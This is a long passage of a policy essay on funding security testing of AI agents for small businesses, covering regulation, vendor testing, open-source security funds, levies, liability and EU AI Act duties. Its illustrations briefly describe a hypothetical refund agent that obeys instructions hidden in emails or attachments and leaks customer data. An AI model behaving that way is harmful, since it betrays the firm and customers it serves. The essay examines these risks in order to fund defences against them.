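Williams and colleagues' main worry about direct regulation is the number and variety of firms. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year. Regulation tends to burden small firms most, and some might leave the market or never enter it. Others might ignore the rules because they lacked the resources to comply or thought nobody would check, and regulators would need more staff to catch them. Williams and colleagues also fear that the quality of specialised safety work could fall if many more firms had to do it.

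They also doubt that firms modifying a model can always spot the risks they create. One study they cite found that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can weaken its safeguards. A firm that can access the model only through the provider's service may be unable to investigate or repair the damage. But the original developer can't foresee every modification either, so making it responsible for everything would leave gaps.

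Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance for everyone and binding rules for the original developers, who would have to consider how others might modify their models. They also recommend continuing to monitor the firms that modify models, and expect that a few may eventually need direct regulation. One possible rule would apply only to firms that modify an already regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards or have other reason to think the risk has become unacceptable. These firms would register with an authority and show that they had kept the risk within bounds. Williams and colleagues found verifiable examples of harm from modified models "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because it is hard to prove that the modification caused the harm.

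Their worry is about the cost of satisfying a regulator, which can be much higher than the cost of a test, so it doesn't show that small deployers should pay nothing. To reduce the burden, they suggest that a modifying firm might meet its duty by showing that its version stays within the limits the original developer's safety case already covers. The equivalent for a deployer would be paying only to test what it had added.

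### Too little skill and too few assets

Someone at the bicycle shop would still have to commission the test, describe the agent's permissions, tell a serious tester from one who runs a cheap scan, understand the report and get the flaws fixed. As DSIT's survey showed, security in a firm this small often falls to the office manager. CoSAI's advice on putting its framework into practice won't help much, because it proposes a governance committee with an executive sponsor and five leads, and filling those roles would take half the shop's staff.

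Small firms buy expertise they don't have. The shop's owner probably can't audit the accounts or rewire the building, but can hire a qualified accountant or electrician. Red-teaming has no comparable qualification that shopkeepers would recognise, but acting on the results may be easier than choosing the tester. If the tester recommends human approval for refunds over $50, the owner can change the setting that afternoon. If the tester finds that the model follows instructions hidden in attachments, the owner can't retrain the model but can stop the agent from opening attachments.

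Sometimes the best response is to give the agent less power and skip the expensive test. AWS describes a support assistant that only drafts replies, which staff review before sending. With this assistant, the bicycle shop might spend $750 a year on approvals, plus some time checking replies, instead of $5,000 on testing an agent that acts alone. The assistant could still disclose private information in a draft, as AWS warns, but staff would have a chance to notice. The shop has little reason to choose the weaker agent unless it bears the cost of failure. This seems to me the strongest argument for charging deployers, and it applies even to owners who know nothing about red-teaming.

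It does not apply to owners with little to lose. Suppose the shop has $40,000 in assets and a 1% chance each year of a data leak that would do its customers $1 million of harm (invented figures again). The expected harm is $10,000 a year, but the shop can lose no more than its $40,000, so its own expected loss is only $400 a year. A $5,000 test that removed the risk would be well worth the price to the shop and its customers together, but not to the shop alone.

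Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof" because it can't pay the damages a court orders. Its customers bear the unpaid losses without compensation, which brings back the moral hazard that charging deployers should prevent. The problem is serious for leaks of customer data but mild for fraudulent refunds, which come out of the shop's own account. Requiring deployers to test before launch would avoid the problem, because they would pay while they still had money. But it would also impose on small firms the fixed costs that worry Williams and colleagues.

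### One test for thousands of customers

Few small firms build everything themselves, and their vendors could spread the cost of red-teaming across their customers. If a help-desk vendor sells the same refund agent to 2,000 shops, a $50,000 test costs $25 per shop (invented figures). The vendor employs engineers who can understand the results, and it probably has more assets than a typical shop. It also knows more about refund fraud than the model's provider, because all its customers use the agent for the same job.

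Microsoft advises organisations to start with ready-made products because these demand the least responsibility and expertise from the customer. It expects customers who build their own applications on its cloud to secure those applications. Under CoSAI's scheme, the vendor of a ready-made product is responsible for the application's design and safety systems, while the customer remains responsible for its own data, configuration, business rules and workflow.

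Some of this pooling already happens. Microsoft builds safety systems into its ready-made products and into the service it sells to developers. AWS supplies every Bedrock agent with a standard check that uses a model to judge whether incoming text is safe, but the customer has to switch it on. AWS also offers Security Agent, a service that uses AI agents for penetration testing and whose own security is checked by outside auditors. AWS appeared in a promotional session for start-ups with DarkHunt, a testing firm that has a catalogue of adversarial tests. OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, which makes testing tools. Shared tools should make testing cheaper, but each customer must still decide to test its own system.

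Vendors and marketplaces are much less willing to promise that they have tested anything. IPsoft, an automation software vendor, warns customers that AI outputs are "not tested, verified, endorsed or guaranteed" to be accurate. The warning covers accuracy, not security, and IPsoft may well test its products, but a customer couldn't rely on that testing. OpenAI does not verify the third-party apps that connect to ChatGPT and accepts no obligation to review them. Most of the marketplaces in the Model Context Protocol dispute published a researcher's test add-on without objection. According to ISACA's *The Shared Responsibility Model for Responsible AI*, companies between a provider and its customers should secure their own platforms and also pass the provider's obligations on to those customers. A deployer at the end of the chain, such as a bicycle shop, may therefore receive more obligations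 than protection.

Even a thorough test of the vendor's template leaves out what each customer adds. Suppose the vendor tests its agent with order lookups and refunds. The bicycle shop then uploads an old returns policy that promises refunds without proof of purchase, and connects its accounting software, which holds suppliers' bank details. The agent can now read a stranger's email, see the bank details and send a reply. Each connection might be safe alone, but the vendor never tested them together. It couldn't test every possibility, since ten optional connections allow 1,024 combinations, before counting anyone's documents. Responsibility for those documents can also be unclear. CoSAI calls for exactly one accountable party for each component, yet for applications built on a rented platform it marks the documents an AI system retrieves as "shared".

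The vendor can reduce the gap by limiting what customers may change. It could test the riskiest settings it allows, require approval for refunds over $200, and prevent uploaded documents from changing that limit. A shop that stayed within those settings could mostly rely on the vendor's test, but if it connected its accounting software, it would pay to test that connection, much as Williams and colleagues suggest for firms that modify models.

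Vendors need a reason to do this work, and large customers may give them one. CoSAI recommends that buyers ask for evidence, including red-team results from model providers, penetration-test summaries from platforms, and evidence relevant to the specific product from vendors of ready-made AI. A vendor might ignore such a request from a bicycle shop, but would probably answer a national retailer that wanted the same refund agent. If the vendor found and fixed a flaw in the template because of the retailer's questions, the shop would also get the fix, without having paid for it or known to ask.

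## The case for a common fund, and the lesson of open-source security

In that example, the bicycle shop got a fix only because a national retailer happened to want the same agent. A common fund would pay for such work deliberately and share the results with everyone. The closest precedent is open-source software, code that anyone may use, copy and change without charge. Companies and governments have tried to jointly fund its security since 2014, with mixed results.

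### Why shared testing goes short of money

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't reduce what is left for others, and if people who haven't paid can't easily be excluded. Street lighting is the usual example. In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson showed that a community should keep buying such a good as long as the combined benefit of one more unit to all its members exceeds the cost of that unit. A single buyer weighs that cost against only their own benefit, and so stops much sooner.

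Much of what red-teamers produce is close to a public good. Once someone has worked out how to check whether an agent obeys instructions hidden in attachments, a thousand shops can use the method as easily as one. They can also share an attack library, a collection of inputs that have fooled AI systems before. A finding about a shared flaw can benefit all of them too, if someone repairs the flaw.

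A company can put its attack library behind a paywall, but then small firms go without it, even though serving them would cost almost nothing. Attack libraries also go out of date, because providers train their models to resist the published attacks and criminals who read them try variations. A library therefore needs new work every year, which a single donation can't sustain.

Users do pay for some of what they share. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained that a group with one very large member often gets some of a public good, because that member gains enough to buy a little alone. Suppose a basic attack library costs $100,000 a year (all figures here are invented). It is worth $150,000 to a large provider and $100 to each of 5,000 small deployers, so the provider buys it and the deployers use it free. A thorough library would cost $400,000 and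 be worth $200,000 to the provider and $300 to each deployer. The extra $300,000 would buy $1,050,000 in extra benefits, but the provider would receive only $50,000 of them, so it keeps the basic version. Free tools from large companies are therefore not evidence that the long tail has enough of them.

Open-source software has the same problem on a much larger scale, since most users never pay for it. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes an essay for the Association for Computing Machinery, which cites an estimate that firms would spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist.

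### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and the funds that followed

OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts connections to websites. In April 2014, researchers announced that a bug in it, called Heartbleed, let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. The internet-monitoring firm Netcraft estimated that half a million websites were vulnerable. Banks and governments relied on OpenSSL, yet the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, plus some income from contract work.

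Within three weeks, the Linux Foundation had persuaded Google, Microsoft, Amazon and other large companies to join the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Each promised $100,000 a year for at least three years, about $3.9 million in all. The money paid for two full-time developers at OpenSSL and an audit of its code, and supported other neglected projects, such as the software that synchronizes computers' clocks. The computer scientist James Walden compared OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed, and found in 2020 that its code quality and working practices had improved substantially. The publicity had also brought in volunteers and other donors, so not all of the improvement can be attributed to the Initiative.

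The next emergency came in December 2021 from Log4j, a library that Java programs use to record what they do. A flaw called Log4Shell let attackers take control of servers running the library. A handful of volunteers with day jobs maintained Log4j, and some of the world's largest companies had built it into their products. In July 2022, a US government review board concluded that vulnerable copies would probably remain in use for a decade or longer.

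By then the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation body formed in 2020, had absorbed the Core Infrastructure Initiative. In February 2022, OpenSSF launched Alpha-Omega with $5 million from Google and Microsoft. Alpha would work closely with the most important projects, and Omega would use automated tools to look for flaws in thousands of smaller ones. That May, the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF published a broader security plan that would cost $150 million over two years. Companies initially pledged $30 million.

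Alpha-Omega had made over 70 grants totalling more than $20 million by March 2026, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). Mark Ryland of AWS, one of the donors, credits the programme with important fixes across Node.js and PyPI, which JavaScript and Python programmers depend on. Nobody can count the attacks these grants prevented. Money for open source is also spread unevenly. Zorz notes that the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, took in $2.4 million in 2024, less than 1% of the Linux Foundation's income.

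Germany has tried public funding through its Sovereign Tech Fund, which began in 2022 and is now the Sovereign Tech Agency. The agency signs contracts with maintainers, the people who look after a project and decide what goes into its official version. It put about €600,000 into Log4j, and by late 2024 it had spent more than €20 million on some 60 projects. Its contracts can cover routine upkeep, which donors often overlook because it gives them nothing to announce.

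AI companies joined in on a larger scale on 17 March 2026, when Anthropic, AWS, GitHub (Microsoft's code-hosting site), Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega and the OpenSSF. Two Google executives, Kotsovinos and Flynn (2026), wrote in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* that the money would help move security beyond finding vulnerabilities "to actually deploying fixes".

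*Tech Giants Give Peanuts to the Open Source that Powers Them* (2026), an article first published in The Register, contrasts the gift with the donors' combined market value of $7.7 trillion. Market value is a poor guide to what a company can spend in a year. The article's figures on maintainers are more telling, with 60% unpaid and only 26% of those who earn anything making more than $1,000 a year. The article also reports a proposal to replace charity with support contracts or fees based on use. Even in the announcement of the gift, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel, said of the volume of AI-generated reports, "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem".

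### Cheap findings and expensive repairs

Christopher Robinson of the OpenSSF estimated that a popular open-source project used to receive two or three bug reports a week (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). By March, some projects were receiving hundreds at once. OpenSSL's team said its security inbox had gone from nine messages a month to about 70 (Poireault, *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, 2026). Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws.

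Many early AI reports were wrong. curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January because each false report took hours to check. Robinson says the quality improved sharply in the spring, but good reports also take time. The security team of the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped all routine work from 17 September to 6 October so that its volunteers could rest. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, notes that the team still published 34 vulnerabilities in September, more than in any previous month.

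These reports create their own externality. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) points out that a contributor may get the credit while the maintainer is left with the work. A fund that pays only for discovery can therefore make maintainers worse off. In July one maintainer, Stanley (2026), told a security mailing list that projects needed people to take over dull everyday chores, so that experienced members had time for security. Stanley said they did not need outside consultants to tell them what to fix.

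Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of generous spending on discovery. The $100 million takes the form of credits for using the Mythos model, and Anthropic also promised $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Partners can use the credits to write repairs as well as to find flaws, but a credit can't buy a volunteer's evening. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported, or plans to report, to open-source projects. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives the position on 2 November:

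| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Total | 7,349 |

The counts come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a review by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. The review also reports that Anthropic's models flagged 11,813 more possible flaws between early September and early November, while the number marked fixed rose by 15.

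That second comparison is too harsh. On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 reported flaws that maintainers have patched. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this figure includes every released fix, even if the maintainers never answered the report, while only 217 of those flaws are marked "fixed" in the ledger. The same mismatch existed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared 421 patched flaws on the dashboard with 202 in the ledger. By the dashboard's count, maintainers released 208 more fixes over the next two months. Neither count includes what partners such as Microsoft repaired in their own products.

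Even so, only 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws had been fixed, about one in eight. Anthropic has a backlog too. Its models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, of which outside security firms had checked 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 had reached maintainers this way. Anthropic sent another 3,225 directly, without the independent check, and acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they lack the capacity to report.

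Anthropic responded with a free scanning service. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) offers regular scans to important projects that sign up. The reports arrive without human review, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as suited to projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Understaffed projects, which most need help, are therefore the least able to use it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had published verdicts on 25 by early November, judging 19 not to be vulnerabilities and six to be minor ones. Experts have examined curl's code unusually thoroughly, so other projects may get more from a scan.

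GitHub and Microsoft ran a pilot that put more work into each report, reducing thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A Taiwanese news report, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (商傳媒, 2026), describes the process. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining flaw by hand and worked out a repair, spending about two days on each project. One ImageMagick maintainer said that just understanding an ordinary security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

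By 15 November the six projects had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, but only 14 of those fixes had reached users in a new release. That is 14% of the flaws, compared with 12% for Glasswing, where Anthropic's count of 629 fixes includes only released ones. The pilot's reports were presumably newer, and more releases should follow. On the other hand, all six projects had already been through a GitHub programme that gives each project $10,000 and three weeks of security training (Bellini, 2026, *What I learned securing Sniffnet with the GitHub Secure Open Source Fund*). The pilot shows that careful checking helps maintainers write fixes, but not yet that it gets many more of them to users. Cornelißen, whose small bug-finding service also checks every report, says that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings, although he has an obvious interest in the method.

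AI could lower the cost of fixing flaws, as it has lowered the cost of finding them. Google credits its CodeMender agent with 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. But *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested two leading models of mid-2026 on six difficult flaws and found that few of their patches worked completely. Some blocked one route for attackers but left others open, and some changed how the software behaved. Newer models may do better, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to trust the patch.

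Some newer programmes pay for repair directly. In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced Akrites, a shared emergency team to which member companies contribute engineers as well as money. IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell also repairs open-source packages, mainly for Red Hat's business customers. A firm that sells repairs to subscribers avoids free-riding, but small businesses, such as a twelve-person bicycle shop, are unlikely to subscribe.

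### The October outages

PHP is the programming language behind about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its maintainers released an emergency update for two flaws that let attackers take over a server. Krebs (2026) reported in *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* that nearly all of those sites needed the update. Greig (2026) reported in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that owners took hundreds of websites offline as a precaution or while they installed it. Nine days later, Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world had largely escaped a wave of mass hacking.

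Researchers had noticed the underlying bugs in 2024. Nobody fixed them then because they seemed impossible to exploit. In 2026 a security team called Calif found a way to exploit them with help from AI.

The outages renewed demands for funding. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* (Quintin, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that corporations should give money and people to the projects they use. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* points out that the PHP project had only one full-time employee, as OpenSSL had in 2014.

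PHP did have some donors. The Sovereign Tech Agency paid for a security audit of PHP's core in 2025. In May 2026, The PHP Foundation (2026) announced an Alpha-Omega grant for a new security team. The grant paid for one full-time security engineer for six months and some wider work, according to Laravel News' *The PHP Foundation Launches an Ecosystem Security Team*. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) says the team had already spoken to 35 maintainers and passed on hundreds of possible flaws in projects that use PHP. A project with more staff might have fixed the 2024 bugs as a precaution. An extra scan that year would have helped less, because researchers already knew about the bugs and had wrongly dismissed them.

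### Which AI components resemble open source

Joint funding suits open source because the people who maintain the code often earn nothing from those who use it, and because anyone can read the code and propose a fix. The provider of a closed model, by contrast, charges for access and is the only one who can retrain the model. A charitable grant to test such a model would relieve a large company of a cost that it could include in its prices. If the fund instead paid outside researchers, they could find flaws but would have to wait for the company to fix them. This would reverse the arrangement in Glasswing, where a rich company finds flaws for volunteers to repair.

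Repairing a model also differs from fixing ordinary software. A software bug usually sits in a few lines of code, and a good patch removes it. A model's tendency to follow hidden instructions is spread across billions of weights. Even if a fund could pay for more training, that would usually make the behaviour rarer without ending it.

A fund could still help by paying for independent measurements of closed models. If testers attacked every major model in the same way and published the results each quarter, the bicycle shop could see which was hardest to fool before choosing one. No single shop would pay for a comparison that any shop could read, and buyers would have reason to doubt one that came from a provider. Published results would also give providers a commercial reason to fix flaws that the fund couldn't fix itself.

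The connectors that link models to databases and payment accounts are much closer to ordinary open source. Individuals and small teams write many of them, and outsiders can read and fix the code. Two of the six projects in the GitHub and Microsoft pilot, FastMCP and AutoGPT, were AI components of this general sort. FastMCP helps developers build connectors for the Model Context Protocol, and AutoGPT runs agents. Existing funds can therefore cover part of the AI supply chain without changing their rules.

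But a fund can't buy a repair that the maintainers don't want. In the protocol dispute, OX Security had already paid for the research and proposed four changes, and Anthropic declined to alter the design. A wealthy company also backed the official software kits. Before paying for a repair, a fund should check that lack of money is what is delaying it.

Agent frameworks, the software developers use to build agents, vary more. Volunteers run some, while LangChain's comes from a company that also sells services to its users. The code may be equally open in both cases, but a grant does more good when a framework earns no revenue. If a framework's owner has paying customers, those customers could ask for the tests and pay for them.

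Open-weight models fall in between. Outsiders can partly improve a downloaded copy by fine-tuning it, but they usually lack the data and computing power to repeat the original training. A fund's tests, like the publisher's own, would probably do the most good before release, especially if the publisher is a university or a small company with no income from downloads.

None of this covers the flaws that the bicycle shop creates when it connects its accounting software. A fund could subsidise tests of individual shops, but the cost rises with every shop it helps. In the earlier illustration, a shop needed a subsidy of just over $2,000 before it would buy a $5,000 test of its own agent. Subsidising 10,000 such shops would cost more than $20 million, about as much as all the grants that Alpha-Omega had made by March 2026. For the same money, a fund could spend years maintaining attack libraries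 that every deployer could use.

### Grants, levies and public testing bodies

Voluntary grants are quick to arrange, and the donors often know the software well. But much of the money for open source arrived only after disasters, and donors can stop giving when their priorities change. They may also influence what a fund examines. Anthropic, AWS, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all support Alpha-Omega. This matters little when the money pays for repairs to an encryption library, but a fund that ranked the safety of those companies' models would need stronger protection from its donors.

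A levy would prevent free-riding by making payment compulsory. Suppose providers sell $50 billion of access to their models each year (an invented figure). A levy of 0.1% would raise $50 million a year, four times the March 2026 gift. If providers passed it on in full, a shop that spent $480 a year on its model would pay an extra 48 cents. Careful shops would still subsidise careless ones, but by so little that the pricing objection hardly matters.

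Britain already has a similar charge, the economic crime levy, which is meant to raise about £100 million a year from banks, law firms and other businesses with duties to prevent money laundering. It exempts firms with revenue below £10.2 million, and a levy on AI models could likewise exempt small providers. Open-weight models would again be the hardest case, since a levy could cover the companies that host them but not the firms that run downloaded copies themselves. Legislators would also have to protect the money from a finance ministry that might prefer to spend it elsewhere.

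Governments can also pay for testing from general taxation. The Eclipse Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects in Europe, argues that Europe should invest in open-source security as shared infrastructure. For AI models, Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 with £100 million of public money, and it has a smaller American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have expertise that a new fund would take years to assemble, and neither depends on selling models. However, they concentrate on severe dangers such as help with weapons or large cyberattacks, and their early access to unreleased models has depended largely on voluntary agreements with the companies. They could test how vulnerable models are to refund fraud, but they would need more staff or have to cut back their present work.

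In July 2026 the US government also launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that is supposed to receive reports of software flaws and speed up repairs. This kind of public coordination could save maintainers from reading duplicate reports, even if it doesn't pay them.

### Free tools and the purchase of Promptfoo

Some shared testing tools already exist, and their funding shows that a "common fund" can take different forms. Inspect, which Britain's institute released in 2024, lets testers write and run evaluations of AI models. British taxpayers paid for it, and anyone may use it. The chipmaker Nvidia supports garak, which tries many known attacks on a model, and Microsoft publishes PyRIT, which helps testers automate their own attacks. The tools are free to download, but someone still has to set them up, pay for the model's use during the tests and interpret the results.

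Nvidia and Microsoft resemble the large member in Olson's theory. They need these tools for their own work, and sharing the code costs them little. They have less reason to write instructions that an office manager could follow, or to support help-desk software that only a few hundred small shops use. A fund could pay for those additions at a fraction of the cost of building a new tool.

In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a start-up whose popular open-source tool for testing AI applications works with models from many companies. So a shop whose agent runs on Anthropic's Claude can test it with software that OpenAI pays to develop. OpenAI presumably expects to benefit, since businesses are more likely to buy agents they can test, but its rivals' customers benefit too.

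The purchase also makes the tool less independent. OpenAI now employs the people who decide which attacks to add and how to score the results, and it has little commercial reason to publicise a test on which its own models do badly. It might also be slow to support a rival's newest features. Users can check for some of these problems because the code is public, but they can't easily tell which attacks are missing.

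OpenAI and Promptfoo said that the tool would remain open source. Its licence offers some protection if that changes, because anyone may copy the existing code and develop it separately. But the licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep adding new attacks, and without them the tool would gradually lose its value. Some of Promptfoo's attack generation has also relied on the company's own servers, which an independent copy would have to replace. A common fund could pay a few independent maintainers to contribute attacks and keep a working copy. Users could then switch to that copy if OpenAI neglected the free version or favoured its own models.

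## The case for letting liability and insurance decide

Someone has to choose which tests and repairs a common fund buys. Supporters of liability would leave those choices to whichever firm is legally responsible for the loss. That firm could test the product, pay someone else to test it, buy insurance or give the agent less power, and it would have good reason to pick the cheapest option.

The economist Ronald Coase supplied the theory in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). One of his examples is a rancher whose cattle trample a neighbour's crops. Coase argued that if the two can bargain at no cost, they will settle on the cheapest way to prevent the damage, whichever of them the law makes liable.

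Suppose an email trick costs the bicycle shop $2,000 a year in false refunds (all figures are invented). The shop could pay a freelancer $1,500 to stop it, but the fix would cost its help-desk vendor only $500. If the vendor is liable, it fixes the problem to avoid the claims. If the shop is liable, it offers the vendor perhaps $800, which is cheaper than the freelancer and gives the vendor a profit. The vendor does the work in both cases, and the law affects only who pays for it.

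Coase stressed that bargaining is costly in practice. When it costs too much, the loss stays where the law places it, even if another party could have prevented it more cheaply. Calabresi therefore wanted the law to place losses on the least-cost avoider.

### Where bargaining fails

A large bank and a model provider can bargain. They might spend $30,000 on lawyers to decide who tests what, a small sum beside a contract worth millions. The bicycle shop pays $480 a year for its model, so an hour of a lawyer's time could cost more than the shop would gain by negotiating, and it accepts the standard contract. The shop's customers can't bargain because they have no contract with the provider and may not know it exists.

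Causes are also hard to trace. Suppose the agent emails a customer's address to a stranger. The model followed an instruction hidden in an incoming email, the shop had told the agent to be as helpful as possible, and the vendor's connector gave it access to every order. Each firm holds part of the evidence. Running the same incoming email through the model again may not reproduce the leak, because the model's output varies and the provider may have since replaced it. An expert who could sort this out would charge far more than most victims lost, so most never sue.

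Courts need a liability rule even in clear cases. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm that its defective product causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. A negligence rule makes a red-team report valuable evidence, but courts need a standard for judging it. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) surveys 123 articles on such design choices. Many liability proposals hold a firm liable only if it failed to follow good practice and a flaw harmed someone. They must also account for users who didn't install a patch.

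Liability also does little to deter judgment-proof firms, which are too poor to pay damages. Compulsory insurance could solve this, as it does for drivers, but only if an insurer will sell the policy.

The present arrangement is not necessarily better. *Realigning Incentives to Build Better Software* (Biczók, Romanosky and Liu, 2025) argues that consumers bear most of the harm from bad software, so developers have too little reason to improve it. The security expert Bruce Schneier makes a similar argument about businesses. His *Information Security and Externalities* proposes dividing liability among the software's seller, the author of the attack tool, the attacker and the network's owner, instead of leaving the owner with the whole cost.

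Software companies reply that lawsuits would distract them from security. Henry Young of the trade group BSA told The Record that companies thinking about liability might spend less time on "higher-value activities". Other opponents point out that phishing does enormous damage without exploiting a flaw in anyone's software.

Some security firms have nevertheless accepted liability voluntarily. In 2014, WhiteHat Security promised to refund its fees and pay up to $250,000 of a customer's costs if criminals hacked that customer. It later raised the maximum to $500,000. *Lemons and Liability* (Woods, 2023) treats such warranties as evidence that liability needn't destroy a software market and can reward sellers whose products work. A red-teaming firm could make a similar promise, which would help a shopkeeper who can't otherwise tell a serious test from a cheap scan.

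### Two models of software liability

Economists have modelled this problem for ordinary software, where the vendor writes a patch and each customer decides whether to install it. In *Security Patch Management* (2008), Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Zhang study a model with one vendor and one customer. Flaws keep appearing, and the vendor releases patches at regular intervals. Each release costs the vendor money, each installation costs the customer money, and damage grows while a flaw remains unpatched. The vendor chooses its schedule first, and the customer responds.

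Total costs are lowest when the customer installs every batch of patches as soon as it comes out. But installation is a nuisance, so the customer may install only every second or third batch. The paper compares two remedies. If the vendor pays part of the customer's installation cost, the release and installation schedules can match at the lowest total cost. If the vendor instead pays part of the damage, total costs can't reach that minimum unless the schedules already matched, because the vendor has more reason to release patches quickly but the customer has less reason to install them.

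August and Tunca (2011), in *Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security*, add many users on a shared network. A user who doesn't patch makes the network more dangerous for everyone else. The vendor sets the price, users decide whether to buy and patch, and some attacks are "zero-day" attacks, which exploit a flaw before a patch exists. The paper asks how three policies affect social welfare, the total benefit to vendor and users after costs. When the vendor has time to invest in better security, the results depend heavily on how common zero-day attacks are:

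| Policy | Zero-day attacks unlikely | Zero-day attacks likely |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for losses | Can raise security investment and welfare | Ineffective |
| Vendor pays for patching | Paying the full cost can be best | Paying part of the cost helps if patching is cheap, but not if it is expensive |
| Government sets a security standard | Can beat both kinds of liability | Partial payment for patching works better if patching isn't too expensive |

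If the vendor has no time to improve the software, liability for losses doesn't help. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* summarizes a model in which loss liability mostly lowers welfare in the long run too. A vendor facing claims may invest more in security, but it also tends to raise its price, and some users then give up software that was worth having.

Prompt injection resembles a zero-day attack that never ends, since no patch fully removes it. If the model applies, making AI providers pay for every loss could do little good and might lead them to price out small shops. But two of its assumptions fit AI imperfectly. An easily fooled refund agent mostly endangers its own shop and customers, not every other shop on the network. And a provider can update a hosted AI model itself, so the shop has nothing to install.

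The shop may still have to check that its agent follows the refund rules after each update. A provider could pay part of that cost, much as both papers suggest for patching. The August summary also proposes a discount for customers who agree to patch promptly, because vendors can verify whether they do. An AI provider might similarly offer a discount to shops that switch on a standard check for malicious input, since it can usually see that setting even though it can't see the refund limit.

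### What European law requires

The clearest legal duty to red-team is in Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2024. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. But the tests must look for large-scale dangers, such as those to public health and security, so a provider could comply without checking whether its model would wrongly give a stranger a $200 refund.

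The bicycle shop would not take on this duty if it fine-tuned a model on its old emails. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The Act regulates finished AI systems differently from models. It classes some uses as "high-risk", including recruitment and credit scoring, and puts most duties for those systems on their providers. Article 15 requires protection against attackers who try to alter how these systems behave. A refund agent isn't high-risk. But if the shop told its agent to rank applicants for a mechanic's job, the agent would probably become a high-risk system, and the shop would become its provider under Article 25. The shop would also become a provider if it substantially modified a high-risk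 system that someone else had built, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. A firm that only uses a high-risk system has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, changed this division of labour. The EU adopted it on 8 July 2026, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates its entry into force to 27 July. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the original provider of a system to help any firm that becomes its new provider, including by sharing information about the system's known failure modes and, where relevant, giving technical access for testing. Companies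 that supply a model or tool for a high-risk system must also agree in writing what information and access they will give. Regulators can fine firms that break either rule.

These duties could make a small firm's test much cheaper, because the tester wouldn't have to rediscover what the supplier already knew. One large exception is that an original provider owes its successor no help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A cautious provider can add that restriction to its terms at no cost. The duty on suppliers of models and tools has no such exception, although it excludes most free and open-source components other than general-purpose models.

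The Omnibus also eases the burden on small firms. They can use a simplified form for technical documentation, and many can follow a simpler version of the required quality-management system. Authorities must consider a small firm's economic viability when setting penalties. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to open at least one "regulatory sandbox", where firms can test systems under supervision. But a firm whose system needs a third-party assessment under the EU's AI Office must itself pay the assessor.

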